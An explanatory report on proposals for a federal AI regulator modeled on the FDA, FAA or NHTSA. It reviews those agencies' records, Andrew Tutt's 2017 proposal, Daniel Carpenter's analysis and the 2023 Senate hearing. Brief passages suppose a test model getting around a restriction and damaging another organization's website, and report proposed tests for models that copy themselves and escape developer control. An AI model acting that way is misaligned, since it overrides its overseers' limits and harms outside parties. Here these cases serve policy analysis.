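# Proposals for a dedicated AI safety regulator modeled on the FDA, the FAA or NHTSA

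## How the FDA, the FAA and NHTSA regulate safety, and what their record shows

Since the mid-2010s, lawyers, scientists, technology executives and US senators have proposed a federal agency for artificial intelligence, with power to license the companies that build the most capable systems or to approve those systems before release. They usually cite existing safety regulators as models: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft and, less often, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for cars. The three work differently. The FDA decides whether a drug may go on sale. The FAA approves an aircraft's design and leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale.

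### The FDA: approval before sale

The FDA's control of new drugs is the clearest American example of premarket approval, which bars a product from sale until an agency has reviewed evidence about it and agreed. The company produces that evidence and pays for it. The FDA's outline, *The Drug Development Process*, begins with laboratory and animal tests to answer basic questions about safety. The company then files an "investigational new drug" application for permission to test the drug on people. According to the FDA's *New Drug Development and Review Process*, staff at the agency's drug center use the application to decide whether the drug is suitable for clinical trials. Trials may begin if the staff raise no objection within 30 days.

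In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose and the obvious side effects. In Phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients with the disease to get early evidence of whether it works. In Phase 3, they typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients, and the FDA bases its approval decision mostly on these results.

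The company then submits everything in a new drug application. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, as the Hemophilia Federation of America's *What is a Drug, as Defined by the FDA?* explains. Reviewers examine the evidence and the proposed label, inspectors visit the factory, and the agency either approves the drug or sends a letter listing the deficiencies. Approval covers a stated use. Reviewers decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who would use the drug that way, so they may approve a cancer drug with risks they wouldn't accept in a headache treatment.

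Monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale because trials miss some safety problems. Biotility, a training program at the University of Florida, notes that it is impossible to have complete information about a drug's safety at the time of approval. In a 2017 study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that 71 of the 222 new drugs and biological products the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 later had a significant safety event, in most cases a new warning. Only three were withdrawn from the market for safety reasons.

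Congress gave the FDA these powers after two disasters. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Massengill had checked the product's flavor and appearance but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. The FDA seized the stock on the legal ground that the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the bottle contained none. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This was weaker than today's rule because an application took effect automatically, normally after 60 days, unless the FDA objected.

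The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had held up the American application by repeatedly asking for better safety data. The drug never reached general sale in the United States, although the company had supplied it to some 20,000 Americans through doctors as an experimental product. In 1962 Congress passed amendments that ended automatic approval, tightened control over trials and required "substantial evidence" that a drug works for its claimed use. Thalidomide was a failure of safety, and the FDA's 1938 power to review safety had largely kept it off the American market, yet the main thing Congress added was proof of efficacy. Senator Estes Kefauver had already been seeking that requirement in a bill that grew out of hearings on drug prices.

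The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of that addition in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman modeled the flow of new drugs before 1962, using mainly the size of the market, and then predicted how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law. The model predicted about 40 a year, while the actual figure was about 16. Peltzman estimated the value of the missing drugs from how much patients and doctors bought at given prices, and weighed it against the savings from keeping useless drugs off the market. If doctors had been wasting much money on useless drugs before 1962, sales of those drugs should have dropped as doctors gained experience with them, but Peltzman found little sign of that. The estimated net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

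The before-and-after design is weak because introductions of new drugs were already falling by 1962, and thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas addressed this problem in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of efficacy. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline therefore had causes other than the law, but the gap between the countries still suggests that the law substantially reduced the number of new drugs per research dollar.

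Peltzman's finding about useless drugs has held up less well. After 1962 the FDA had expert panels re-examine the drugs it had cleared on safety alone since 1938. By 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Companies had kept selling many of them for years, which suggests that the market did not quickly weed out drugs that didn't work.

### The FAA: certificates and delegated checks

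Federal certification of aircraft dates from the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which the young aviation industry wanted because it needed the public's confidence. In June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and two years later Congress created what is now the FAA. The collision exposed weaknesses in air traffic control more than any fault in the aircraft.

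The first of the three documents an airliner needs is a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design, without which no aircraft of that design may enter service. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the process starts with agreement on the "certification basis", the exact set of regulations that the design must meet. The FAA sets this basis and can write special conditions for features that the existing rules do not cover. The manufacturer drafts a plan showing how it will demonstrate compliance with each regulation, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA judges whether those methods are sound. Prototype inspections and flight tests follow. Unlike drug reviewers, who weigh benefit against risk, aircraft certifiers mostly check a design against a detailed rulebook, written partly in response to decades of accidents.

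The second document, a production certificate, lets the manufacturer build copies of the approved design once the FAA has audited its factory and quality system. The third, an airworthiness certificate, is issued for each aircraft and confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

Manufacturers carry out more than 90 percent of aircraft certification work, according to a Government Accountability Office finding cited in AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*. Federal law allows the FAA to delegate examination, testing and the issuing of certificates to qualified private parties, and the agency's *Delegated Organizations* describes the program through which it authorizes whole companies. Boeing's authorized unit consists of Boeing employees who represent the FAA. This arrangement saves the government from hiring many more aerospace engineers, but it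 makes the agency depend on people whose salaries the applicant pays.

Airlines have a very good safety record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. No US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

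The later of Barnett and Torra's periods includes the two accidents that most damaged the FAA's reputation. In March 2017 the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1967 design. Larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS could act on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing had removed references to it from the material pilots received. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

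The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old models, and that the Boeing staff who did delegated certification work were not adequately independent. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, was harsher. It blamed regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it is meant to control, and argued that if a compliant airplane could crash twice in five months, the rules themselves were at fault. The charge was not purely partisan, since a Senate Commerce Committee investigation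 under Republican chairman Roger Wicker found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

The two diagnoses require different remedies. More independence would help against capture, but it would not by itself improve FAA engineers' understanding of Boeing's software.

The FAA took back from Boeing the issuing of airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the agency also capped MAX production at 38 a month, a limit that had risen to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. Their findings were comparable, and the FAA returned the whole task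 to Boeing from July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026).

The trial was sensible but narrow. It tested whether Boeing's staff can tell if a finished aircraft matches its approved design, and MCAS was part of the approved design. The FAA has moved more slowly on design review. It approved the smaller MAX-7 in August after "almost a decade" of work, and required changes to flight-control software and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency approved the largest model in October, also after years of delay. The inspector general still lists as open a recommendation to update the rule on changed versions of existing aircraft, which is the rule that brought the MAX to market.

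### NHTSA: standards, self-certification and recall

Car crashes were killing about 50,000 people a year by the mid-1960s, and Ralph Nader's best-selling *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked carmakers. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966 in response to this pressure rather than to a single disaster, and the first federal standards took effect in 1968.

NHTSA publishes performance standards, which specify a result, such as a car's maximum stopping distance, and largely leave the engineering to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then declares that its vehicles comply and can sell them without a certificate from NHTSA. This self-certification differs from what Boeing does, although headline writers use the same word for both. Boeing's delegated staff issue a government certificate under FAA authority that the agency can withdraw, as it did in 2019. Unlike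 NHTSA, European governments approve car models before sale.

NHTSA checks vehicles after they go on sale. It buys and tests some of them, investigates complaints, and can order a recall, which requires the manufacturer to fix or take back products that are unsafe or break a standard. NHTSA (2022) counted more than a thousand recalls in a year, affecting 22.8 million vehicles. But the system depends on somebody noticing the defect, and the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found problems in NHTSA's defect investigations in 2015 and again in 2018. Manufacturers can also sell a new feature immediately if no standard covers it. Tesla introduced its Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2015 and recalled about two million cars over its safeguards against driver inattention in December 2023.

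NHTSA has the most detailed estimate of its own effect. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) uses evaluations of how well each safety technology works in real crashes to estimate how many more people would have died without it. It estimates that these technologies saved more than 860,000 lives from 1968 to 2019 and added about $1 trillion to the cost of vehicles and fuel.

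NHTSA's press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* overstates the standards' effect by crediting them with all 860,000 lives saved. Simons and colleagues attribute 552,174 of those lives, or 64 percent, to the standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers adopted voluntarily. Even the smaller number depends on a guess about what manufacturers would have adopted without the standards. Electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, was in about half of new light trucks and vans by 2007, five model years before it became compulsory. The estimate also depends heavily on seat belts, which the standards required in cars from the start. Fewer than 15 percent of people wore them in 1983, but more than 80 percent did by 2007, and state laws requiring belt use contributed much to that increase.

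The death rate fell about as fast before NHTSA existed as it has since, which is a further reason for caution about crediting the agency with the whole decline since 1966. Federal statistics put the rate at about 24 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921, 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2019. These figures imply an average decline of slightly over 3 percent a year up to 1966 and about 3 percent a year afterward. NHTSA may still have contributed to the later decline, because better roads, better emergency care and more experienced drivers had produced much of the early improvement, and the rate had stopped falling in the early 1960s.

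### Why the agencies' own effect is hard to isolate

A federal rule applies to every manufacturer at about the same time, so there are rarely unregulated manufacturers for comparison. Other pressures on manufacturers also tend to arrive with the rule. In 1968, the year of the first car standards, a federal appeals court held in *Larsen v. General Motors* that a manufacturer could be liable for a design that made crash injuries worse, so carmakers faced the threat of lawsuits as well as regulation.

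Competition also complicates the count. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, attributes improvements in cars to both federal standards and consumer ratings, and began its own crash tests in 1995 to push manufacturers beyond the legal minimum. NHTSA issues some of the ratings itself, so it may be responsible for part of the "voluntary" share of lives saved. It may also be responsible for equipment that companies install early because they expect a mandate. In aviation, competition has both encouraged and undermined safety. Airlines and manufacturers lose business after a crash, but House investigators listed production pressure among the causes of the MAX disasters.

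In a second study, in 1975, Peltzman argued that drivers of safer cars took more risks, enough to cancel the benefit of the early standards. Later researchers have generally found a much smaller effect. The evaluations behind NHTSA's estimate, which are based on actual crashes, point to large gains from belts and stability control, though they are weaker evidence about who deserves credit for that equipment.

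Part of the FDA's effect on drugs cannot be observed, because a company that expects a refusal may drop a compound before applying. Nobody can then find out whether the compound would have harmed patients, as thalidomide did, or been an effective treatment.

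## Andrew Tutt's 2017 proposal and the comparison between algorithms and drugs

In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued that the government needed its own permanent body of experts on robots and AI. He cited the case of Toyota drivers who reported that their cars had sped up on their own. Congress ordered a search for electronic causes, but NHTSA lacked the software expertise, so it turned to NASA, whose engineers found no electronic fault in 2011. Calo pointed out that agencies were separately facing similar problems with driverless cars, drones, surgical robots and automated stock trading. Lawmakers were also making avoidable mistakes. In 2011, Nevada's legislature defined "autonomous vehicles" so broadly that the law covered ordinary cars with automatic braking, and it had to repeal the definition.

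The commission would have been a small group of engineers and lawyers who funded research and advised other agencies, legislators and courts, without making rules or punishing companies. Calo called a full enforcement body "deeply inadvisable" at that stage. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, doubted that the commission would stay advisory. Calo had described it as the "kernel" of an agency that might one day regulate robotics in earnest.

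### From advice to approval

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed an agency whose approval companies would need before selling or distributing the most complex and dangerous algorithms. To get approval, a company would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that it had taken adequate steps to prevent misuse. Tutt built on Calo's paper but proposed regulating algorithms rather than robots, because he thought the new difficulty came from software that learns, whether or not it controls a robot.

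A person writes every instruction in a conventional program and can usually trace an error back to one of them, whereas in machine learning a person writes a procedure that adjusts itself to fit examples. Tutt compared the chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, with Giraffe, from 2015. Deep Blue's programmers set by hand most of its roughly 8,000 criteria for judging a position, while Giraffe developed its own criteria by playing against itself for 72 hours. Machine-learning software is hard to predict and to explain afterward. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities", and its engineers could offer several possible reasons without knowing which was right.

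Responsibility for harm would therefore be hard to measure. Courts know roughly what a negligent driver is, but a self-driving car might cause one collision deliberately to avoid a worse one, and an investigator could easily mistake that for a malfunction. Harm would also be hard to trace. If a hiring algorithm rejected too many women, the cause might be a programming error, past discrimination recorded in the training data, or chance. Finally, responsibility would be hard to assign, because one company can write the code, another can sell the training data, and a third can adapt the product for a use that neither of the others expected.

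Tutt conceded that state courts had adapted accident law to the automobile. But lawsuits come after the harm, and he expected them to work too slowly against algorithms that do small damage over a long time or cause rare disasters. State legislation would produce standards that vary from state to state. If existing federal agencies regulated algorithms, NHTSA and the FAA might apply different rules to the same algorithm in a car and in a drone, and neither would easily learn from the other. Tutt also expected companies to welcome a new federal agency if its rules overrode state rules and shielded them from some lawsuits.

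The argument that oversight is scattered across agencies does not clearly justify giving a central agency the power to approve algorithms. Tutt accepted that a central agency would be useful for its expertise even if other agencies kept primary authority over their own technologies. Calo's proposed commission would also have supplied expertise.

### What the agency would do

Tutt gave the agency three roles. It would set standards for performance and design, and guidelines for dividing liability among programmers, sellers and users. It would require disclosure, which could be as light as having outside experts certify an algorithm's code or as heavy as making a company publish technical details that state law protects as trade secrets. And it would approve certain algorithms before sale. To exempt most software from scrutiny, it would first sort algorithms into types, for which Tutt offered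 a possible scale:

| Type | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White Box | Follows fixed instructions |
| 1 | Grey Box | Not fully fixed, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black Box | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation |
| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself repeatedly |

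The leading models of 2026 are at least Type 3, since they can pass a Turing test and are as hard to explain as Type 2 algorithms.

Tutt's scale ranks algorithms by how well people understand them in Types 0 to 2 and by their ability in Types 3 and 4. It does not rank them by danger. A film recommender can be a black box, for example, but Tutt saw little danger in its failures. The agency would still have to decide which uses were dangerous enough to need approval.

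Under Tutt's proposal, approval could carry conditions. The agency might approve a cruise-control algorithm for highways only, and using it elsewhere could then bring legal penalties. Tutt called this "off-label" use, but the proposed ban is stricter than drug law. The FDA restricts companies from promoting a drug for unapproved uses, but doctors may prescribe it for them and often do. A ban on off-label use also requires the agency to specify the approved uses. Developers sell general-purpose models for writing, programming, research and almost any other task, so it is unclear what use would fall outside the approval.

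### How much testing a standard would take

Tutt's sample performance standards cover narrower products. A hiring algorithm's shortlist could not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20 percent. A self-driving car would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95 percent confidence, and in fewer than 80 injuries over the same distance. The driving figures come from NHTSA's statistics for 2012, but 1.13 is the rate of deaths. The rate of fatal crashes was about 1.04, because some crashes kill several people.

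To find the necessary test distance, suppose a car only just fails the standard, with a true rate of exactly 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If accidents happen independently, the chance that it has none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*), where *r* is the rate per mile, 0.0000000113. The company can claim 95 percent confidence that its car meets the standard once that chance falls to 5 percent, which happens when *rm* is about 3. Dividing 3 by the rate gives a minimum of about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. If the car has one fatal accident, the minimum rises to about 420 million miles.

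Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, reported 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025, and the total has probably passed 265 million since. But most of those miles came from a commercial service, which Tutt's agency would have allowed only after seeing the evidence. Waymo also updated its software during that time, so the same algorithm did not drive all of those miles. And a standard that counts every accident a car is "involved in" can penalize a car that was not at fault. In January 2025, a speeding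 driver in San Francisco hit several stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

The injury standard is much easier to test, since a car that injured nobody could meet it in under 4 million miles. An agency could approve a car provisionally on its injury record and watch for deaths afterward. The FDA does something similar when it approves a cancer drug for shrinking tumors, before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer.

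### The CFPB model and the end of agency independence

Tutt modeled the agency's structure on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, rather than on the FDA. Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren had made the case for such a bureau in *Making Credit Safer* (2008). They argued that bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but little interest in doing so, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the interest but not the authority. Tutt saw the same problem in the regulation of algorithms.

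The CFPB could write rules and bring cases in court or before its own judges. The president could dismiss its single director only for a cause such as neglect of duty. Tutt thought this structure combined the effectiveness of one leader with the political insulation of a commission. He accepted some risk of regulatory capture because he considered "incoherence and inaction" the more likely alternative.

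Tutt noted that a federal appeals court had ruled in 2016 against the CFPB director's protection from removal, so the new agency might have to be a commission instead. According to Ballotpedia, the Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Seila Law* (2020) and that of the head of a housing finance agency in 2021, but left the older precedent for commissions in place.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The ruling overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to create independent agencies, whose heads the president could dismiss only for cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that issuing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing in the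 government's name all count as executive power, and that officials who exercise it must answer to the president. The ruling would almost certainly apply to a commission that approved or refused AI models.

The Federal Reserve remains an exception. The Congressional Research Service reads a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, as upholding its governors' protection from removal. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that the administration had failed to let Cook argue her case. On either reading, the exception would give a new AI agency little protection, because it depends on the Federal Reserve's particular history.

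Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could leave an agency slow or unable to act. A president could then block every new model by leaving seats empty if products had to stay off the market until the agency approved them, but would let every model through if approval were automatic after a deadline, as it was for drugs under the 1938 law.

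An advisory body might keep more independence. The Supreme Court left open whether officials with no executive power must be removable at will, and Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes the majority as saying Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions. Calo's commission might fit that description, at least if it mainly advised Congress.

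The FDA never had the independence that Tutt wanted to copy from the CFPB. It belongs to a cabinet department, and the president can dismiss its commissioner. But its career scientists have civil-service protection, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may also affect that protection. Losing it could matter more for drug reviews than the president's power to dismiss the commissioner does.

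### Tutt's answers to critics

Tutt expected critics to say that it was too soon to regulate, and replied that algorithms were improving so quickly that "too soon" could become "too late" with almost no time in between. Progress since then supports his reply. He described self-improving algorithms as a fear for twenty to forty years ahead, but nine years later AI models already do part of the research that produces their successors.

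Other critics might say that algorithms do not need such oversight. Tutt answered that some are opaque, complex and able to do grave harm, for example when they run a power grid or assist in surgery. Tutt also rejected the objection that regulation harms innovation, arguing that some regulation was inevitable and that planned, expert rules would be better than slow, piecemeal ones.

Tutt relied even more on the FDA's history. He argued that opponents had resisted the agency at every stage, but that disasters such as sulfanilamide and thalidomide had led the public to support strengthening it, and that Congress could now act on algorithms before a similar disaster. This history shows that a strict regulator can outlast its critics, but it doesn't answer the objection about innovation, because a popular agency can still keep useful products off the market, as Peltzman argued about drugs. It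 also gives little reason to expect early action, since Congress strengthened the FDA only after people had been harmed.

### Whether AI models are enough like drugs

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Daniel Carpenter (2024) examined what an FDA-style system needs to work. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's drug regulation, defines approval regulation as compulsory experiments and a regulator's veto over sale. Drug companies have a strong reason to cooperate because much of their profit depends on approval of their next drugs.

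Several conditions make this possible for medicines. The regulator can define the product and identify the company responsible. It knows most of the harms to look for and can estimate their probability. It can tell when a company is developing a drug and when trials are taking place, and it can see the results. There are few enough companies to oversee, and doctors and insurers help police how drugs are used.

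Frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, meet some of these conditions poorly. A drug is the same molecule for every patient, so statisticians can pool results from thousands of people. But other developers can alter an AI model cheaply by training it further. Carpenter points out that if every altered version counts as a new product, the agency may have too many to review properly. Otherwise, dangerous versions may escape review.

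The list of possible harms is an even bigger problem. Carpenter illustrates it with a simple model from insurance, in which the total loss by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*<sub>*N*(*t*)</sub>

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of harmful events by time *t*, and each *Y* is the cost of one event. To use the model, an insurer must estimate how often events happen and how their costs vary. Doctors can estimate both for liver damage from drugs because they have decades of cases. Nobody has a comparable record of AI models taking over power grids or releasing biological weapons. Even for self-driving cars, where the harm is known and exposure can be measured in miles, these estimates require hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

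Carpenter suggests "speculative pathology", in which people and models describe harms that have not yet happened, as military planners do in war games, so that researchers can start looking for them. This could help an agency design tests, but it would not supply the missing probabilities. Carpenter also warns against banning a product merely because someone can imagine a catastrophe.

The condition about companies looks easier to meet. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only a few firms may be able to afford it, and regulators might detect large training runs from the computing power or energy they use. Carpenter adds that cheaper methods could let many smaller developers build these models, which would make detection harder.

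*An FDA for AI?* (2024), a further version that Carpenter wrote with Carson Ezell, also argues that the drug model fits AI poorly if lawmakers apply it simplistically, and stresses that different parties build, adapt and deploy the same system. Neither paper rules out approval, but both suggest learning first from other forms of regulation. Carpenter gives registration and incident reporting as examples. The FDA itself developed much of its method for judging whether drugs worked before Congress required proof of efficacy in 1962.

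In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, concludes that FDA-style review best suits particular applications, because a regulator can test a product against a stated purpose. The institute doubts that anyone could list in advance all the possible harms of the general models underlying those applications, and recommends at least compulsory documentation for them. The report takes no position on whether to create a new agency, whereas Tutt had wanted one agency with final authority over an algorithm's safety in any product that used it.

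The AI Now Institute sees two advantages in premarket approval that Tutt stressed less. Large technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary expense, but they cannot ignore a refusal to let them sell. Approval also makes companies produce knowledge they would otherwise have little reason to pay for, as it did with drug trials. The institute would extend this to evidence of benefit, since AI policy has concentrated on harm. However, developers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test. Drugs and algorithms also differ in who bears the risk. A patient usually has a doctor with a duty to act in the patient's interest, while an employer or bank may use an algorithm on people who have no say in the choice and may not know about it.

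The FDA already reviews AI in medical devices, where the intended use is fairly clear, but the results have been mixed at best. Stanford HAI's *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* describes a study of 130 such devices that the agency approved from 2015 through 2020. For 97 percent of them, the developers had done only retrospective evaluations, which use existing records instead of following new patients. For 72 percent, the developers had not publicly reported whether they tested the device at more than one site. Stricter requirements could correct much of this. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* says that some AI devices behave unpredictably only after hospitals start using them, which stricter requirements might not correct. It proposes low-cost monitoring after sale.

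Alicia Solow-Niederman (2020), in *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, was more skeptical of a new agency, whether on Tutt's model or Calo's. Private companies hold most of the expertise and resources, and AI's speed and unpredictability strain the usual methods of administrative law. Solow-Niederman proposed governing the data that goes into AI systems, which would introduce public control earlier than a review of the finished product would.

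### Harm before release

Approval at the point of sale does not cover what a company does with a model in its own tests and internal work. For example, a developer might give an unreleased model internet access for a test, and the model might get around a restriction and damage another organization's website. An agency that reviews the model only just before sale would act too late to prevent this. Even after the model went on sale, approval for customers' use would not necessarily govern the company's own experiments.

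Carpenter raises the related risk that outsiders could put an abandoned algorithm to harmful use unless the company had strong cybersecurity. A drug that fails its trials, by contrast, usually goes unused.

Drug law partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to apply to the FDA before testing a new drug on people. Tutt wanted careful trials before sale, but the proposed ban applied to selling and distributing algorithms. A closer equivalent to the drug rule would require companies to get permission before training a model above a set capability threshold or giving an unreleased model internet access. The agency would then have to monitor work inside the companies, and Carpenter considers the difficulty of enforcing restrictions on development one of the greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI.

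## The 2023 Senate hearing and the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework

Congress began to seriously consider licensing AI only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Altman and Marcus asked for a new federal agency, while Montgomery argued against one, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

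### What the witnesses asked for

Marcus took the FDA as his main model. When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules, Marcus first proposed a safety review like the FDA's before a company releases a product widely. He also proposed an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and he wanted public funding for research on making AI trustworthy. He had already told Richard Durbin, the full committee's chairman, that regulating AI probably required a Cabinet-level organization because the technology posed so many risks and changed so quickly.

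A month later, in his written *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) compared the review to clinical trials. A company planning a large release would submit a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that the product is safe enough, and outside experts could demand more data. Small releases for research would need little more than registration. Marcus suggested starting from the FDA's organization chart, with separate directors for different kinds of AI or different risks. In 2024 he also cited the FAA as a model.

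Under this plan, scrutiny would depend on the number of users. Marcus told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a company might release a system to a million or ten million people and discover problems before the system reached 100 million. Drug trials expand in much the same way. The method suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but it is weaker against a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, since a single user could cause the harm.

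Altman proposed stricter regulation at the hearing than in his written testimony. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Registration would only require a company to tell the government about a model, while licensing would require it to get permission. The written statement did not mention a new agency, but at the hearing Altman told Kennedy that he would create one to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke the license.

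Altman also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results. Kennedy then asked in writing which tests a model had to pass before OpenAI released it. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) gave no fixed list. OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as how often a model should refuse a type of harmful request, and at other times judged whether its understanding of the risks had become stable enough. A new agency would therefore have had to devise pass marks that a leading developer did not yet have.

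In the same answers, Altman named air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents for licensing. These industries are licensed differently. A drug company needs approval for each new drug, whereas a chartered bank can introduce most new services without seeking approval for each one. Altman did not say which approach he preferred.

In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She compared AI to a wrench, which can help build a desk or an airplane. Desks and airplanes face different rules because they do different things, even when builders use the same tools. Under her approach, a system that supports decisions on credit or jobs would face strict rules, including tests for bias, while a chatbot that recommends restaurants would face light ones.

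An advantage of this approach is that much of the law already exists. Montgomery pointed out that a company that discriminates in hiring is responsible whether a person or an AI tool made the decision. But Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, objected that the same general-purpose model can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, so a rule about uses gives little guidance on how to regulate the model itself. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, added that nobody yet knew all the high-risk uses.

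Montgomery's opposition to an agency softened during the hearing. She told Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, that she did not think the country needed one, but later agreed with Booker that she could imagine the need. She also agreed with Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers. In June, however, Montgomery's *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023) again asked for enforcement by existing agencies with technical expertise. Mintz's *Leader Schumer Holds Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023) reports that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also thought existing agencies could do the job.

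### The nuclear precedents and CERN

Graham brought up nuclear licensing. He said nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses plants and governs how companies build them. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, repeated the comparison, and Altman called it "a great analogy".

Reactors are in one respect a better precedent than drugs for what Altman wanted, because a company needs the NRC's permission before it starts building one, and Altman told Hawley that models should meet safety standards before training. But engineers can calculate fairly well from a reactor's design how it will behave, while developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. An agency could check a company's security and testing plans before training, but it would have to judge the model itself afterward.

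Nuclear licensing also illustrates what opponents fear. In 2012 the NRC approved the construction of two reactors in Georgia, its first approval since 1978. High construction costs, slow growth in electricity demand and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island explain much of that gap, so it is hard to say how much licensing contributed.

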